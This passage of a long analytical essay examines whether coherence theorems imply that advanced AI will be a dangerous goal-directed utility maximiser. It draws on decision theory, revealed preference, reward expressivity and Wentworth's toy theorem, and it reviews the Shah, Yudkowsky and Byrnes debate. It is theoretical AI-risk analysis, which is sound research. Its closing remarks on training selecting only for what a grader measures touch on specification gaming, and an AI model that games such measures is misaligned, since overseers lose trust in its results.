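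In *Rational Preference*, Dreier (1996) made much the same point about people, and Shah later recommended the article as a fuller version of the post. Suppose someone appears to have circular preferences, choosing X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday. The Y on offer on Monday is slightly different from the Y on offer on Tuesday, if only because the day is different, so a person's behaviour can never prove that their preferences are intransitive. For the same reason, Dreier finds it misleading to tell people to maximise expected utility, and thinks the better advice is to attend to the axioms. People who satisfy the axioms are already maximising a utility function, while those who violate them have none to maximise.

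John Broome, a philosopher and economist, proposed a limit on splitting outcomes in *Weighing Goods* (1991). One may treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, a man called Maurice chooses a trip to Rome over a climbing holiday because climbing frightens him, and staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses climbing over staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. His preferences are circular if there are only three outcomes, but not if staying at home after refusing a climb is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing a trip to Rome. Broome's rule allows this distinction only if it is rational to care about that kind of cowardice.

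With this rule, the axioms again exclude some behaviour. The rule would presumably reject the twitching robot's U, since it's hard to see why anyone should care whether the seventh twitch goes left or right. But applying it requires a judgement about what is worth caring about, which the axioms don't supply. This is awkward for the argument about AI, because people who worry about advanced AI often stress that an AI could value anything, including things that people find pointless. If so, they can't dismiss a utility function on the grounds that no rational agent would care about what it rewards.

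Splitting outcomes creates another problem. To satisfy completeness, Maurice would need a preference between staying at home after refusing a climb and staying at home after refusing Rome. Nobody could offer him that choice, because what he refused is part of each outcome. As Dreier points out, no possible behaviour could reveal such a preference. One response is, roughly, to ask people which distinctions they had in mind. That makes sense if a preference is an attitude, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, where preferring one option to another means finding it more desirable or choice-worthy. It doesn't help someone who defines preferences by behaviour.

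The economist Amartya Sen showed in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that reasonable choices can break a standard condition for consistency. Suppose a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in a bowl, but would have taken it if there had been a second one. Adding the second apple changes the guest's choice between the first apple and nothing, which the condition rules out. The choice is still reasonable, since the guest wants fruit but doesn't want to take the last piece. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would refuse if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the extra option reveals something about the acquaintance.

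Sen argued that there is no purely internal test of whether choices are consistent. A choice doesn't assert anything, so two choices can't contradict each other by themselves the way two statements can. They conflict only given something outside them, such as what the person wants or which rules the person follows. If Sen is right, a list of an AI's choices isn't enough to tell whether it is coherent. One also needs some idea of what the AI is trying to do, which the coherence argument was supposed to provide.

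### Rewriting moral theories

Moral philosophers have had a parallel debate. Consequentialists think the right action is always the one with the best outcome, but many other theories seem to disagree. Suppose you have promised to help a friend move house, and by breaking your promise you could prevent two strangers from breaking similar promises. If broken promises are bad, the outcome with one seems better than the outcome with two. Yet many people think you should keep your word.

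To "consequentialise" this view is to rewrite it as a view on which people should bring about the best outcome. In *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), Dreier argued that this can be done by including whatever matters in the theory as part of the outcomes. In this view, it matters whether you yourself break a promise, so your ranking of outcomes counts your own broken promises as worse than other people's. Each stranger's ranking likewise counts that stranger's own broken promises as worse. Everyone then does the right thing by bringing about the outcome that is best from their own point of view.

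Campbell Brown proved in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that some moral theories cannot be redescribed this way, given a precise definition of consequentialism. One kind holds that there are moral dilemmas in which everything a person could do is wrong. A ranking of finitely many outcomes always has at least one at the top, so a theory that permits the best outcome always permits something and cannot allow such dilemmas.

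Brown's definition also requires a single ranking for everyone, which excludes Dreier's method. To see how much this matters, suppose a theory requires people to be loyal to their own country. A spy has to cross a river by the north bridge or the south bridge, and a guard can watch only one of them. The spy ought to use the bridge the guard isn't watching, and the guard ought to watch the bridge the spy is using.

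| If | then | so this outcome | is better than this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| the guard is north | the spy should go south | spy south, guard north | both north |
| the spy is south | the guard should go south | both south | spy south, guard north |
| the guard is south | the spy should go north | spy north, guard south | both south |
| the spy is north | the guard should go north | both north | spy north, guard south |

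Each outcome in the third column is beaten in the next row, and the last row returns to the start. So no single ranking fits the theory, however much detail the outcomes contain. Using separate rankings for the spy and the guard removes the problem.

Both results stand, because Dreier and Brown use different definitions. But many philosophers think that rewriting every moral theory as consequentialist would be empty even if it succeeded. Robert Nozick had already dismissed such rewritings as gimmicky in 1974. If every moral theory is consequentialist, then you learn nothing about which actions are right from hearing that a theory is consequentialist. The rewritten theory also seems to get the explanation backwards. It implies that you should keep your promise because the outcome in which you keep it is better, but that outcome was ranked higher only because you should keep your promise. Shah's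 U has the same defect.

Dreier concluded instead that if one can rewrite the theories so easily, the line between consequentialism and its rivals was never very important, and that what matters is whether everyone shares one ranking. Bales's objection to the argument about AI is similar, since it implies that the interesting claims are the ones that restrict which utility functions an AI could have.

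### What an agent would have chosen

The first reply to Shah is that the construction gets harder the more we know about the agent. A single record of behaviour is the easiest to fit because, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out, the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. But for many systems we can find out what they would have done in other circumstances, and the same utility function has to fit those choices too.

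Suppose a warehouse system chooses couriers, and an observer can find out what it would choose at any odds. Like the customer in the earlier example, the system is indifferent between certain delivery tomorrow and the same gamble. Its utilities must then match the customer's, so the observer can predict that it will choose courier B over courier A. If it chooses A, no utility function over delivery today, delivery tomorrow and a lost parcel fits its choices. Evidence could therefore refute the claim that the system maximises expected utility.

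Two conditions make this possible. The first is that the probabilities are given. If the observer may invent the system's beliefs as well as its utilities, choosing A is easy to explain. The system might believe A delivers today 65% of the time instead of 60% and loses 5% of parcels instead of 10%, which would put A ahead. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes probabilities as given, so it can't be used to work out what the system believes.

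The other condition is that the outcomes stay the same from one choice to the next. Knowing the whole policy isn't enough, because U is built from it. If the odds appear on the system's screen, they are part of its history, and U can assign 1 to choosing A when those odds are shown. The claim has content only if "delivered tomorrow" is the same outcome whatever the odds were and whichever other courier was available.

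Shah accepts that expected utility maximisation isn't an empty idea when one knows an agent's counterfactual behaviour, and grants that this might be a reason to change the post's title to "Coherence arguments do not imply AI risk". But Shah thinks the main point still holds. People could learn a good deal about what a particular AI system would do in other situations, and then judge how coherent and how goal-directed it is. The argument Shah was attacking includes no such facts, because it assumes only that the AI is intelligent.

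## How the ranking changes with what has to be represented

For every policy, some utility function ranks it first, yet no Markov reward function expresses the task of staying on one side of the road. Both can be true because fitting a policy only requires ranking that policy first, whereas the road task requires ranking two policies above two others. The two-state cycle is small enough that we can count how much each requires.

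### Counting on the cycle

The table covers the four deterministic policies. It has 14 acceptable sets, one fewer than the earlier table, because it leaves out the set that contains all four policies. A reward of 0 for everything expresses that set.

| Target | Possible targets | Markov reward | One LTL formula | Any function of trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single best policy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
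| An acceptable set whose members must beat the rest | 14 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| An acceptable set whose members must also tie | 14 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| A strict ordering of all four policies | 24 | 8 | 0 | 24 |

With Markov reward, the best policy depends only on which choice gives more reward in A and which gives more in B, so any of the four policies can rank first.

Markov reward can make any single policy the best or the worst, so it can express all 4 acceptable sets with one member and all 4 with three members, which leave out only the worst policy. Of the six pairs, it can express the four whose policies share a choice. For example, LL and LR both go left in A, and a large enough reward for that choice puts them ahead of the other two policies. It can't express the remaining pairs, the road task and "exclusive or", so it can express 12 sets in total.

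If the acceptable policies must also tie, reward can favour left, right or neither in each of the two states, which gives nine combinations. Favouring neither in both states makes every policy acceptable, so excluding that combination leaves eight. The choice of standard is easy to miss. For example, Abel and Ho drop the requirement that good policies tie when they restate the result of Abel and colleagues.

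In a strict ordering, the worst policy must be the opposite of the best, because it makes the lower-reward choice in both states. Any of the four policies can be best, and the middle two can come in either order, which gives 8 orderings.

A free function of trajectories has no such limits. Each policy produces one trajectory from A and another from B, and no two policies share a trajectory. The designer can therefore give each policy any score by assigning that number to both of its trajectories.

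An LTL formula can pick out one policy's trajectories, as "always left in A and right in B" does for LR. Joining such formulas with "or" can express any set of acceptable policies, with a score of 1 for policies in the set and 0 for the rest. But LTL can't express a strict ordering of the four policies, because that needs four different scores and a formula allows only three. A policy scores 1 if it satisfies the formula from both starting states, ½ if from only one, and 0 if from neither.

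If ties are allowed, how the agent starts determines which framework can express more orderings in this small world. When a coin flip decides where the agent starts, LTL can express 51 of the 75 orderings, all those with at most three levels, and Markov reward can express 17. When the agent always starts in A, a deterministic policy scores 1 or 0, so LTL can express only 15 orderings, while Markov reward can still express 17.

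The gap between targets also widens quickly. A cycle of three states has eight deterministic policies, and Markov reward can still make any of them the single best. But the eight policies have 40,320 strict orderings, and Markov reward can express only 96 of them, or one in 420. The 96 come from the three differences between left and right, one for each state. These can have any signs (8 ways) and any order of size (6 ways), and the largest can be more or less than the other two combined (2 ways).

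### Equivalences that depend on arbitrary functions

Some of the seventeen ranked frameworks are equally expressive only because designers may use any mathematical function. Subramani and colleagues prove this for two that look quite different. One lets the designer assign any utility to each trajectory. The other sums discounted Markov rewards along the trajectory and then applies any function the designer chooses to the total.

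The proof uses rewards and a discount factor that give every trajectory a different total. In the cycle, the reward can be 0 for left in A, 1 for right in A, 2 for left in B and 3 for right in B, with a discount factor of 0.1. An agent that follows LR from A receives 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on, for a total of 0.3030… From B, its total is 3.0303… Each digit corresponds to one action, so the trajectory can be recovered from the total, and a second function can map each total to any utility. To express "exclusive or", this function returns 1 for the totals that LR and RL can produce and 0 for those of LL and RR.

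The same four rewards would work for any other goal. All the information about the goal is in the second function, much as Shah's utility function contains the policy it is supposed to explain.

The construction also needs impractical precision in larger environments. The discount factor must be less than one divided by the number of possible transitions. With 100 states and 4 actions, there can be 40,000 transitions, so recording each step takes between four and five decimal digits. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, which is enough for three steps.

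Subramani and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest repeating the comparison under restrictions, such as requiring functions to be continuous or limiting the number of reward functions. They leave that work for later, but some of the consequences are easy to derive.

A continuous function can't turn a tiny difference between totals into a large difference in utility. This doesn't limit which rankings of deterministic policies the framework can express in the cycle, because only eight totals are possible and a continuous curve can pass through any eight points. It matters when an agent can stay where it is or leave for good. Leaving after a million steps gives almost the same discounted total as never leaving, so it must have almost the same utility. The framework therefore can't rank "never leave" first and every policy that eventually leaves equally low, although LTL and limit-average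 reward can. The framework can still express everything that reward machines can, because they also give little weight to the distant future.

The effect of requiring the function to be increasing depends on where the function is applied. In transformed reward, it is applied to a policy's average total reward. A strictly increasing function leaves the ranking of those averages unchanged, so the framework can express only what plain Markov reward can. It could express "exclusive or" only because it used the absolute value, which falls before it rises.

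Applying the function to each trajectory's total before averaging instead keeps some of the extra expressivity. The cautious designer from the parcel example can use a function that rises more slowly after the first parcel. "Exclusive or" still can't be expressed, because a policy that makes the higher-reward choice in both states has the highest total from either starting state, and its opposite has the lowest. LR and RL are opposites, so they can't both rank above LL and RR.

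Some useful goals need a function that rises and then falls. Abel and Ho mention recent work on goals such as keeping a running total within a range. Banning such functions would make the mathematics tidier but exclude a thermostat's goal.

Limiting the number of reward functions can affect what a framework can express if it scores a policy by applying any function to several expected rewards. The equivalence proof uses one reward function for each transition, but one for each free probability in the policy is enough. With 100 states and 4 actions, this reduces the number of reward functions from 40,000 to 300, because three action probabilities in each state determine the fourth.

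The cycle needs two reward functions, one that rewards left in A and one that rewards left in B. With only one, some policies must tie. Suppose left earns a reward of 2 in A and 1 in B, and right earns 0 in both. A policy that tosses a coin in A and goes left in B then has the same average reward as LR, so any function of that average ranks them equally. If the agent never randomises, one reward function is enough, because the four deterministic policies earn different rewards and a function of the reward can put them in any order.

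### Which policies count

Abel and colleagues compare only deterministic policies, while Subramani and colleagues also include policies that choose at random. Both consider only stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. Adding policies can only make it harder for a framework to represent a goal, because it must rank more of them correctly. Proofs that one framework can't match another therefore all still hold when policies may depend on history, but some proofs that two frameworks are equally expressive fail.

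Two agents in the cycle choose between left and right at random. One tosses a new coin at every step. The other tosses a coin only at the first step and repeats that choice forever, which requires memory. At any given step, both are equally likely to go left or right. With a discount factor of 0.9, so that later visits count for less, the expected number of times each agent makes each choice in each state is 2.5. Any framework that uses only these expected counts must rank the two agents equally.

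If a reward machine gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent repeats its previous choice, the first agent's expected total is 4.5 and the second's is 9. Among stationary policies, orderings based on expected counts are near the top of the ranking, well above reward machines. Subramani and colleagues point out that once agents can use their history, such orderings can't express everything that reward machines can. Their table of comparisons for history-based policies still has gaps.

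### Fixed and varying discounts

Subramani and colleagues let the designer choose the discount factor, but it must be the same at every step. The theorem in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* lets it differ between transitions, which makes more orderings expressible even in the cycle.

Suppose left in A pays 1, right in B pays 1 and the other choices pay nothing. The discount factor is 0.9, except that nothing counts after the agent goes right in B. The average values over the two starting states are then:

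| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| LL | 5 |
| LR | 1.45 |
| RR | 0.95 |
| RL | 0 |

An agent that goes left in A should also go left in B to keep earning rewards in A. An agent that goes right in A has no such rewards to lose, so it should take the reward for going right in B. With a fixed discount, the better choice in B can't depend on the choice in A, so going right in both (RR) would have to rank last.

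Swapping left and right in either state, or swapping A and B, produces eight orderings of this kind. Markov reward with a varying discount can therefore express 16 of the 24 strict orderings instead of 8. It still can't express the other eight, which rank two opposite policies first and second, because the agent can still reach the best policy by improving its choice in one state at a time. "Exclusive or" and the road task can't be expressed for the same reason.

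### One environment or many

So far the designer has chosen an objective for a single environment. Some tasks need a different reward function in each environment. Abel and colleagues give an example that amounts to two buildings, each with two rooms and two buttons. The agent is equally likely to start in either room, and it must press the first button in room 1 and the second in room 2.

In one building, the first button keeps the agent where it is and the second moves it to the other room, so an agent that does the task ends up in room 1 for good. In the other building the buttons are swapped, and the agent ends up in room 2. If rewards depend only on the state, the designer can express the task in the first building by rewarding room 1 and in the second by rewarding room 2, but no single reward function works in both.

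This example relies on rewards for states alone, since paying the agent for pressing the right buttons would work in both buildings. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on actions too. The cycle provides one for orderings. Suppose a designer wants LL first, LR and RL tied, and RR last, in one environment where the agent always starts in A and another where it always starts in B. Let a be the amount by which left pays more than right in A, and b the same amount in B. The ties require:

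a = γb if the agent starts in A

b = γa if the agent starts in B

Each equation has suitable solutions on its own, such as a = 0.9 and b = 1 for the first when γ is 0.9. Together, the equations give a = γ²a. Since γ is below 1, a and b must both be 0, so all four policies tie. A function of trajectories can express this ordering in both environments, because trajectories that start in A differ from those that start in B.

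A designer can check whether one reward function works in every environment on a finite list by putting the inequalities from all of them into a single linear program. Abel and colleagues conclude that a designer who is unsure which environment the agent will face may be unable to write a suitable reward function. That is right for acceptable sets and orderings, but a single policy is much easier to represent. Rewarding the agent for each action the policy prescribes makes that policy optimal in every environment with the same states and actions. So a reward function that works in all of these environments doesn't necessarily describe a goal in any interesting sense, and the fact that it works in them is no evidence that it does.

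### Preferring to toss a coin

Even an arbitrary function of trajectories can't express some preferences. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two equally ill patients. A designer thinks tossing a coin is fair, and better than simply giving the dose to either patient. If the trajectory records only who gets the dose, the coin toss can't have a higher utility than both results, for the same reason as in the food and water example.

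The argument extends to agents that randomise many times. Such an agent could toss all its coins in advance and write down the results. Given any one list of results, it follows a deterministic policy, which may depend on the agent's history. The expected utility of randomising is the average over all the lists of results, so some deterministic policy must do at least as well.

The mention of history is essential, as an example from Subramani and colleagues shows. In an environment with one state and three actions, an agent's goal is to take each action at least once. A stationary deterministic policy repeats one action forever and fails, while a policy that chooses among all three at random succeeds with probability 1. So among stationary policies, randomising is better for this LTL goal. But an agent with memory can succeed without randomising by taking the three actions in turn.

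With a framework that scores the whole distribution, a designer can favour randomness for its own sake. For example, the designer could score the hospital's policy by the lower of the two patients' chances of getting the dose, which is ½ for the coin toss and 0 for giving the dose to either patient outright. Regularised reward can also include a bonus for spreading choices among actions, and some training methods already reward this kind of randomness.

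### When a result excludes something

An expressivity result excludes something only if the framework's allowed objectives and the situations in which the agent chooses are both fixed, and some possible behaviour fits none of those objectives. There is no such behaviour for a deterministic agent choosing freely among the four policies in the cycle. It will follow one of the four, and Markov reward, LTL and arbitrary functions of trajectories can each rank that policy first.

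Results about orderings don't directly apply to an observed agent either, because it reveals only the policy it follows, not how it would rank the others. To learn more, an observer has to restrict the agent's options. Suppose the observer offers the agent each pair of the four policies and sees which it picks. The six pairs allow 64 possible patterns of choice, of which 24 contain no cycles and so correspond to strict orderings. For each of these 24, some function of trajectories fits the choices without ties. Markov reward with a fixed discount fits 8 of them.

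Observing any of the 40 patterns that fit no ordering would refute the claim that the agent has a fixed utility function over these trajectories and always picks the policy with the higher expected utility. The 16 patterns that fit an ordering but not a Markov reward would refute only the narrower claim that the agent's choices fit a Markov reward. If the utility function may also depend on which two policies were on offer, all 64 patterns fit again.

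## Whether fixing what counts as an outcome gives coherence theorems content

All 64 patterns fit again because the observer may redefine the outcomes after seeing the choices. Economists who study shopping rarely allow this. They treat outcomes as quantities of goods, count a crate of coffee as the same good whatever it costs, and assume that more of a good is better. With these assumptions, they can test exactly whether a list of purchases fits any utility function.

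### What purchases can refute

Suppose the warehouse system orders crates of tea and coffee, and an observer sees two weeks of prices and orders.

| Week | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Order | Cost | Cost of the other week's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10 | £20 | 1 tea, 4 coffee | £90 | £60 |
| 2 | £20 | £10 | 4 tea, 1 coffee | £90 | £60 |

In week 1 the system could have placed the week 2 order and spent the remaining £30 on another crate of each, for a total of 5 crates of tea and 2 of coffee. It chose 1 of tea and 4 of coffee instead. If more is better, the week 1 order must have a higher utility than the week 2 order. But in week 2 the system could have placed the week 1 order and again had £30 left, so by the same reasoning the week 2 order must have the higher utility. No utility function that increases with both goods fits these purchases.

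The general test is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. An order x is revealed preferred to an order y if the buyer chose x when y cost no more, or if a chain of such choices leads from x to y. GARP requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, the buyer never chooses y at prices where x costs less.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved the central theorem in 1967, and Hal Varian later put it in terms of GARP. A utility function fits a list of purchases if it gives each purchase at least as much utility as anything else the buyer could have bought for the same money. For any finite list of purchases at positive prices, some utility function for which more is always better fits the list if and only if the list satisfies GARP.

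One can check this by solving inequalities. Write xₜ for the order in week t and pₜ·x for the cost of order x at that week's prices. Then look for a utility Uₜ for each order and a positive number λₜ for each week, which is roughly the value of an extra pound, such that for every pair of weeks s and t

Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ)

At each week's prices, the other week's order costs £30 less than the one the system placed, so the inequalities are:

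U₂ ≤ U₁ − 30λ₁

U₁ ≤ U₂ − 30λ₂

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −30(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

Now suppose the system had placed the two orders in the opposite weeks, buying more of whatever was cheaper. Each order would have cost £60 in the week it was placed, when the other would have cost £90, so neither choice shows a preference between the two orders. Both choices fit a utility function equal to the lower of 10t + 20c and 20t + 10c, where t is the number of crates of tea and c the number of crates of coffee. In week 1, an order costs 10t + 20c pounds, so nothing the system could buy for £60 scores more than 60, and the order it placed scores exactly 60. The same is true in week 2, when an order costs 20t + 10c pounds.

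The test depends on both of the economists' assumptions. If more needn't be better, a utility function that values all orders equally fits the first set of purchases. If coffee in week 1 and coffee in week 2 are different goods, the two orders can't conflict. Prices also have to change between purchases. If they don't, a buyer who always spends the whole budget can't violate GARP, because each larger budget covers everything that a smaller one could buy.

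### Value only in the final state

For most of what an AI system does, nobody has a list of goods or any assurance that the system wants more of each. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, published in 2024 by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, instead treats the state after a set number of steps as the outcome, and only that state has value. At each step, the agent's choice may depend on the time and the current state, and each action leads to one next state with certainty.

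If all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal. The theorem identifies the policies that are optimal only in that case.

The proof works backwards from the end by dynamic programming. Let u(s) be the value of ending in state s at the final time T. Then

V(s, T) = u(s)

V(s, t) = the highest V(s′, t + 1) among the states s′ that the agent can reach from s in one step

A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a next state with the highest V.

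Suppose parcels leave from two depots. Either depot can use the north hub or the south hub, and each hub serves one town. The warehouse system sends parcels from depot 1 to the north hub and parcels from depot 2 to the south hub. If this policy is optimal, the first choice implies that the north hub's value is at least as high as the south hub's, and the second implies the reverse, so the hubs have equal value. A hub's value is the value of the final state that the policy reaches from there, so a parcel in the northern town must be worth the same as a parcel in the southern one.

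Equalities of this kind can form chains. If A must equal B and B must equal C, then A must equal C. When the chains connect all the final states, every final state must have the same value, and the theorem rules the policy out. Otherwise, values that are not all equal also fit the policy. One can find them by grouping the final states that must have equal values, ranking the groups so that the policy never picks a lower one when it could reach a higher one, and using each group's rank as its value.

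The same equation can test stored estimates of value, which many reinforcement learning programs use to choose actions. Wentworth's earlier post *Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes a game in which a player has ten turns to change a whole number between 0 and 99, and only the final number counts. From 23, the four moves lead to 22, 23, 25 or 70. The value of holding 23 on turn 5 must therefore equal the highest of those four numbers' values on turn 6, whichever final numbers are worth the most. Suppose a program stores a value of 8 for holding 23 on turn 5 and 12 for holding 70 on turn 6. An observer can tell that these estimates can't both be right, whatever goal the program is meant to have about the final number.

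Wentworth calls the theorem a toy, mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. Letting actions have random effects is a small change, but the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in. Such an agent needs beliefs as well as values, and may want to use its surroundings to store information for later.

### Counting the policies

A single decision is the easiest way to see how much the theorem excludes. Suppose there are three states, and the agent can move from any state to any other or stay where it is. A deterministic policy picks a final state for each of the three starting states, so there are 27 such policies. Every final state is available from every starting state, so an optimal policy can end only in states that tie for best.

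| Final states the policy reaches | Number of policies | Values that fit |
|---|---|---|
| The same one from every start | 3 | That state may be better than both others |
| Two different ones | 18 | Those two tie, and the third may be worse |
| All three | 6 | Only equal values |

So 6 of the 27 policies fit only equal values. One of them, staying wherever one starts, is the example in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*.

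With n states, n! of the nⁿ policies are consistent only with valuing every state equally, so the theorem excludes them. For ten states, that is 3,628,800 out of 10 billion, or about 0.04%. The share shrinks as the number of states grows, because a policy is excluded only if each state is where the agent ends up from some starting state. An agent that ends in nine of the ten states, depending on where it starts, still passes, because those nine might be equally valuable and the tenth worse.

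This count uses a lenient rule for ties, under which an agent must never choose a worse option over a better one but may do anything when options are equally good. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* also considers a stricter rule, under which the agent must choose at random between options that tie for best. If a policy never randomises, an observer can then infer that no such ties came up. The only such policies that satisfy the stricter rule are those that reach the same final state from every start, which is 3 of 27 with three states and 10 of 10 billion with ten. With the same outcomes and environment, the lenient rule excludes almost none.

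The choice of rule also affects what circular preferences prove. Suppose a system swaps a cookie for a carrot, the carrot for a pizza and the pizza for a cookie, when it could have kept what it had each time. Under the strict rule, each food must be better than the last, which is a contradiction. Under the lenient rule, the foods only have to be equally good, and the system might still care a lot about something else, such as whether it gets any food at all.

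A stronger theorem is not enough reason to choose the strict rule. A program that finds two options equally good will often take the first on its list, and doing so is not inconsistent. The strict rule also fails when the three-state agent has a second decision. The agent can reach any state on its last move, so all its first moves tie. The strict rule then rejects all 729 deterministic policies, including the one that goes straight to the agent's favourite state and stays there. The lenient rule rejects 162, the same 22% as before.

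In Afriat's theorem, the assumption that more is better serves as a rule for ties. A buyer who passes over a cheaper order has also passed over that order plus whatever the spare money would buy, so the buyer must strictly prefer the order they chose. Wentworth's theorem has no similar assumption, so the lenient count applies unless an observer has separate evidence that the agent strictly prefers one final state to another.

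The theorem allows for agents that fall slightly short of the best result. If every choice comes within some small amount of the best value available, an inconsistent pair of choices shows that the values of two options differ by at most that amount, but not that they are equal. The rest of the argument still holds.

### Aims that are far off in time

Wentworth thinks that coherence is a real constraint when an agent is trying to influence something distant, and empty otherwise. The second claim has a short proof. If utility can also depend on individual steps, a large enough reward for whatever the policy does at each step will outweigh everything that comes later, much as in Shah's construction.

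A similar proof, in the discussion under *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, shows that some short-term utility fits any stored values, however odd they look. For each action, define the utility of taking it as

V(current state, now) − V(next state, one step later)

In the number game, the program values 23 at 8 and 70 at 12, so moving from 23 to 70 has a utility of −4. If it values 25 at 3, moving to 25 has a utility of 5. Either way the total is 8, so the stored 8 was correct after all. (The formula in the discussion subtracts in the opposite order, which is a slip.)

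This makes every action equally good, so it fits the values but doesn't determine which action to take. If we subtract 1 from the utility of every action except the one the policy takes, the policy becomes the only best one and the stored values are still correct. Short-term utility can therefore explain any values and any deterministic policy at the same time.

Wentworth concludes that if an incoherent system maximises anything, its concerns must be mostly short-range, and that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must be close to maximising a utility function over distant things. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* compares this to an electric field. For any field, there is some arrangement of charges that would produce it, but in a region with no charges the field has to obey strict equations.

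In the counts above, though, being further from the end does not by itself constrain a move. If the three-state agent gets a second decision, its first move is further from the end but unconstrained, because the agent can undo it. Early choices matter in the depot example because choosing a hub closes off one of the towns.

The theorem also depends on the final state not recording how the agent got there. Suppose a camera in the three-state world logs where the agent started, and the log is part of the state. There are now nine final states, three for each start, and an agent that starts in one place can never reach the final states for another. Choices from different starts therefore can't conflict, so all 27 policies fit unequal values, even on the strict rule and with value still attached only to the final state. Real environments contain many such records, including bank statements, server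 logs and people's memories, and any of them allows a concern about steps to be restated as a concern about the final state.

Applying the theorem also requires an assumption about which options the agent has. The stay-put policy fails because the agent could have gone elsewhere. If a rock can only stay put, it never passes over a better option, so its behavior is optimal for every utility function. An observer therefore has to decide whether the rock "could" have moved before drawing any conclusion about it from the theorem.

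Passing the test doesn't show that an agent has a goal either. The twitching robot could be wired to twitch just once, to the left. If the final state is the position of its arm, the robot reaches the same state from every start, so its policy is one of the very few that satisfy the strict rule.

### Whether AI systems fall in the restricted class

Wentworth thinks the complaint that anything can count as a utility maximiser is usually a misunderstanding, because coherence concerns utility over specific things. Wentworth exempts Shah, who knew this and was making a different point. In the comments under *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Keith Wynroe accepts the theorem but thinks this answer gives up what made coherence arguments alarming. Wynroe says people start with a claim about every sufficiently intelligent system, then switch to one about utility over a limited range of outcomes when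 they meet Shah's objection. A maximiser of that kind may well be dangerous, but the theorem gives no reason to think an advanced AI will be one.

Wynroe also objects that the theorem begs the question by assuming a utility function over outcomes, when coherence theorems are supposed to derive one from preferences. This seems less fair, because the second half of the proof starts from a policy's choices and builds the values from them. The proof does assume which things can have value, but Wynroe's first objection already covers that.

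Wentworth has two replies. The older is that developers will train AI systems to use resources efficiently, because people care about those resources and can easily measure them. The newer is the claim about distance, which needs only a notion of space and time, not a list of resources. Wynroe responds to the first that a system can have sensible but incomplete preferences about resources without trying to get as much as possible. Wynroe responds to the second that a change of description can turn any short-term maximiser into a long-term one and back, as adding the camera did. Wynroe agrees, though, that a system that makes long-term plans is much more worrying than one that doesn't.

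Shah had already made a short version of this objection in a post now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He grants that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is more interesting when outcomes are states of the world at a moment than when they are whole histories. But he sees no reason to assume that an AI would have a utility function over such states, which also leave out some of the things people care about.

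An agent can also care about both outcomes and other things. A comment under *Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually and to always act with integrity. Suppose Bob works overtime to pay off his debt in one situation, but stays in debt in another where only fraud would pay it off. If the only final states are "in debt" and "debt-free", he has chosen each over the other, so the theorem implies that he values them equally. This is clearly wrong, because he worked overtime to get out of debt.

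An agent that fits only equal values over final states may therefore still have long-term goals. It may pursue distant aims within limits on how it pursues them. This distinction matters because many people would like AI systems to work this way.

### Whether training supplies the premise

Several years after Shah's post appeared, Yudkowsky debated this in its comments with Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky thought Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. He argued that circular preferences among fruit are, in theory, wasteful for the same reason as circular preferences among pizza toppings, but that in practice almost any training process that grades an AI on later outcomes will penalise strategies that go round in circles. In his view, evolution has also selected against such strategies in animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they ranked the things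 they want. Training would still select against circular behaviour, he argued, even if some strange preference over histories would fit it.

Byrnes replied that the argument has two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matter to the agent, for some reason that has to be specified. The second is that, if so, a highly competent agent will behave in the dangerous ways people worry about. Byrnes read Shah as saying only that the second part isn't enough without the first.

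Byrnes accepts that training is a legitimate way to fill in the first part. Developers already train AI systems on tasks where a program checks the final answer, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Competition between developers or carelessness by some of them might also push AI systems in this direction. But these are predictions about what people will do and how training will turn out, and each has counterarguments. Byrnes doubts that advanced AI will inevitably care about almost nothing except outcomes, and thinks the debate should concentrate on this premise.

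Some of the disagreement was about the term "coherence arguments". Another participant in the exchange used it for a broad family that includes Yudkowsky's point about training, while Byrnes used it only for the theorem-like part. The difference doesn't matter here, because the claim about training needs evidence under either usage.

Yudkowsky's argument improves on the one that Shah attacked. AI Impacts describes a pressure on advanced AI to become more coherent, but only "given some minimal initial level of goal-directedness", presumably because an agent with no aims has no reason to correct its own inconsistencies. Selection by a training process doesn't require any initial goal-directedness, because the grader removes policies that score badly whether or not they aim to improve.

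The three-state world shows how strong this selection can be and what it depends on. If a grader gives marks only for ending in state 1 and tests the agent from every start, only one of the 27 policies gets full marks. That policy always goes to state 1, and even the strict rule allows it. If training only ever starts in states 1 and 2, three policies get full marks, and two of them end somewhere other than state 1 when they start in state 3, which the grader never tested. If the grader also takes off marks for moving without permission, and permission never comes, the best policy may be to stay put, which fits only equal values over final states. In each case, the grader selects for consistency in what it measures, in the situations it tests.

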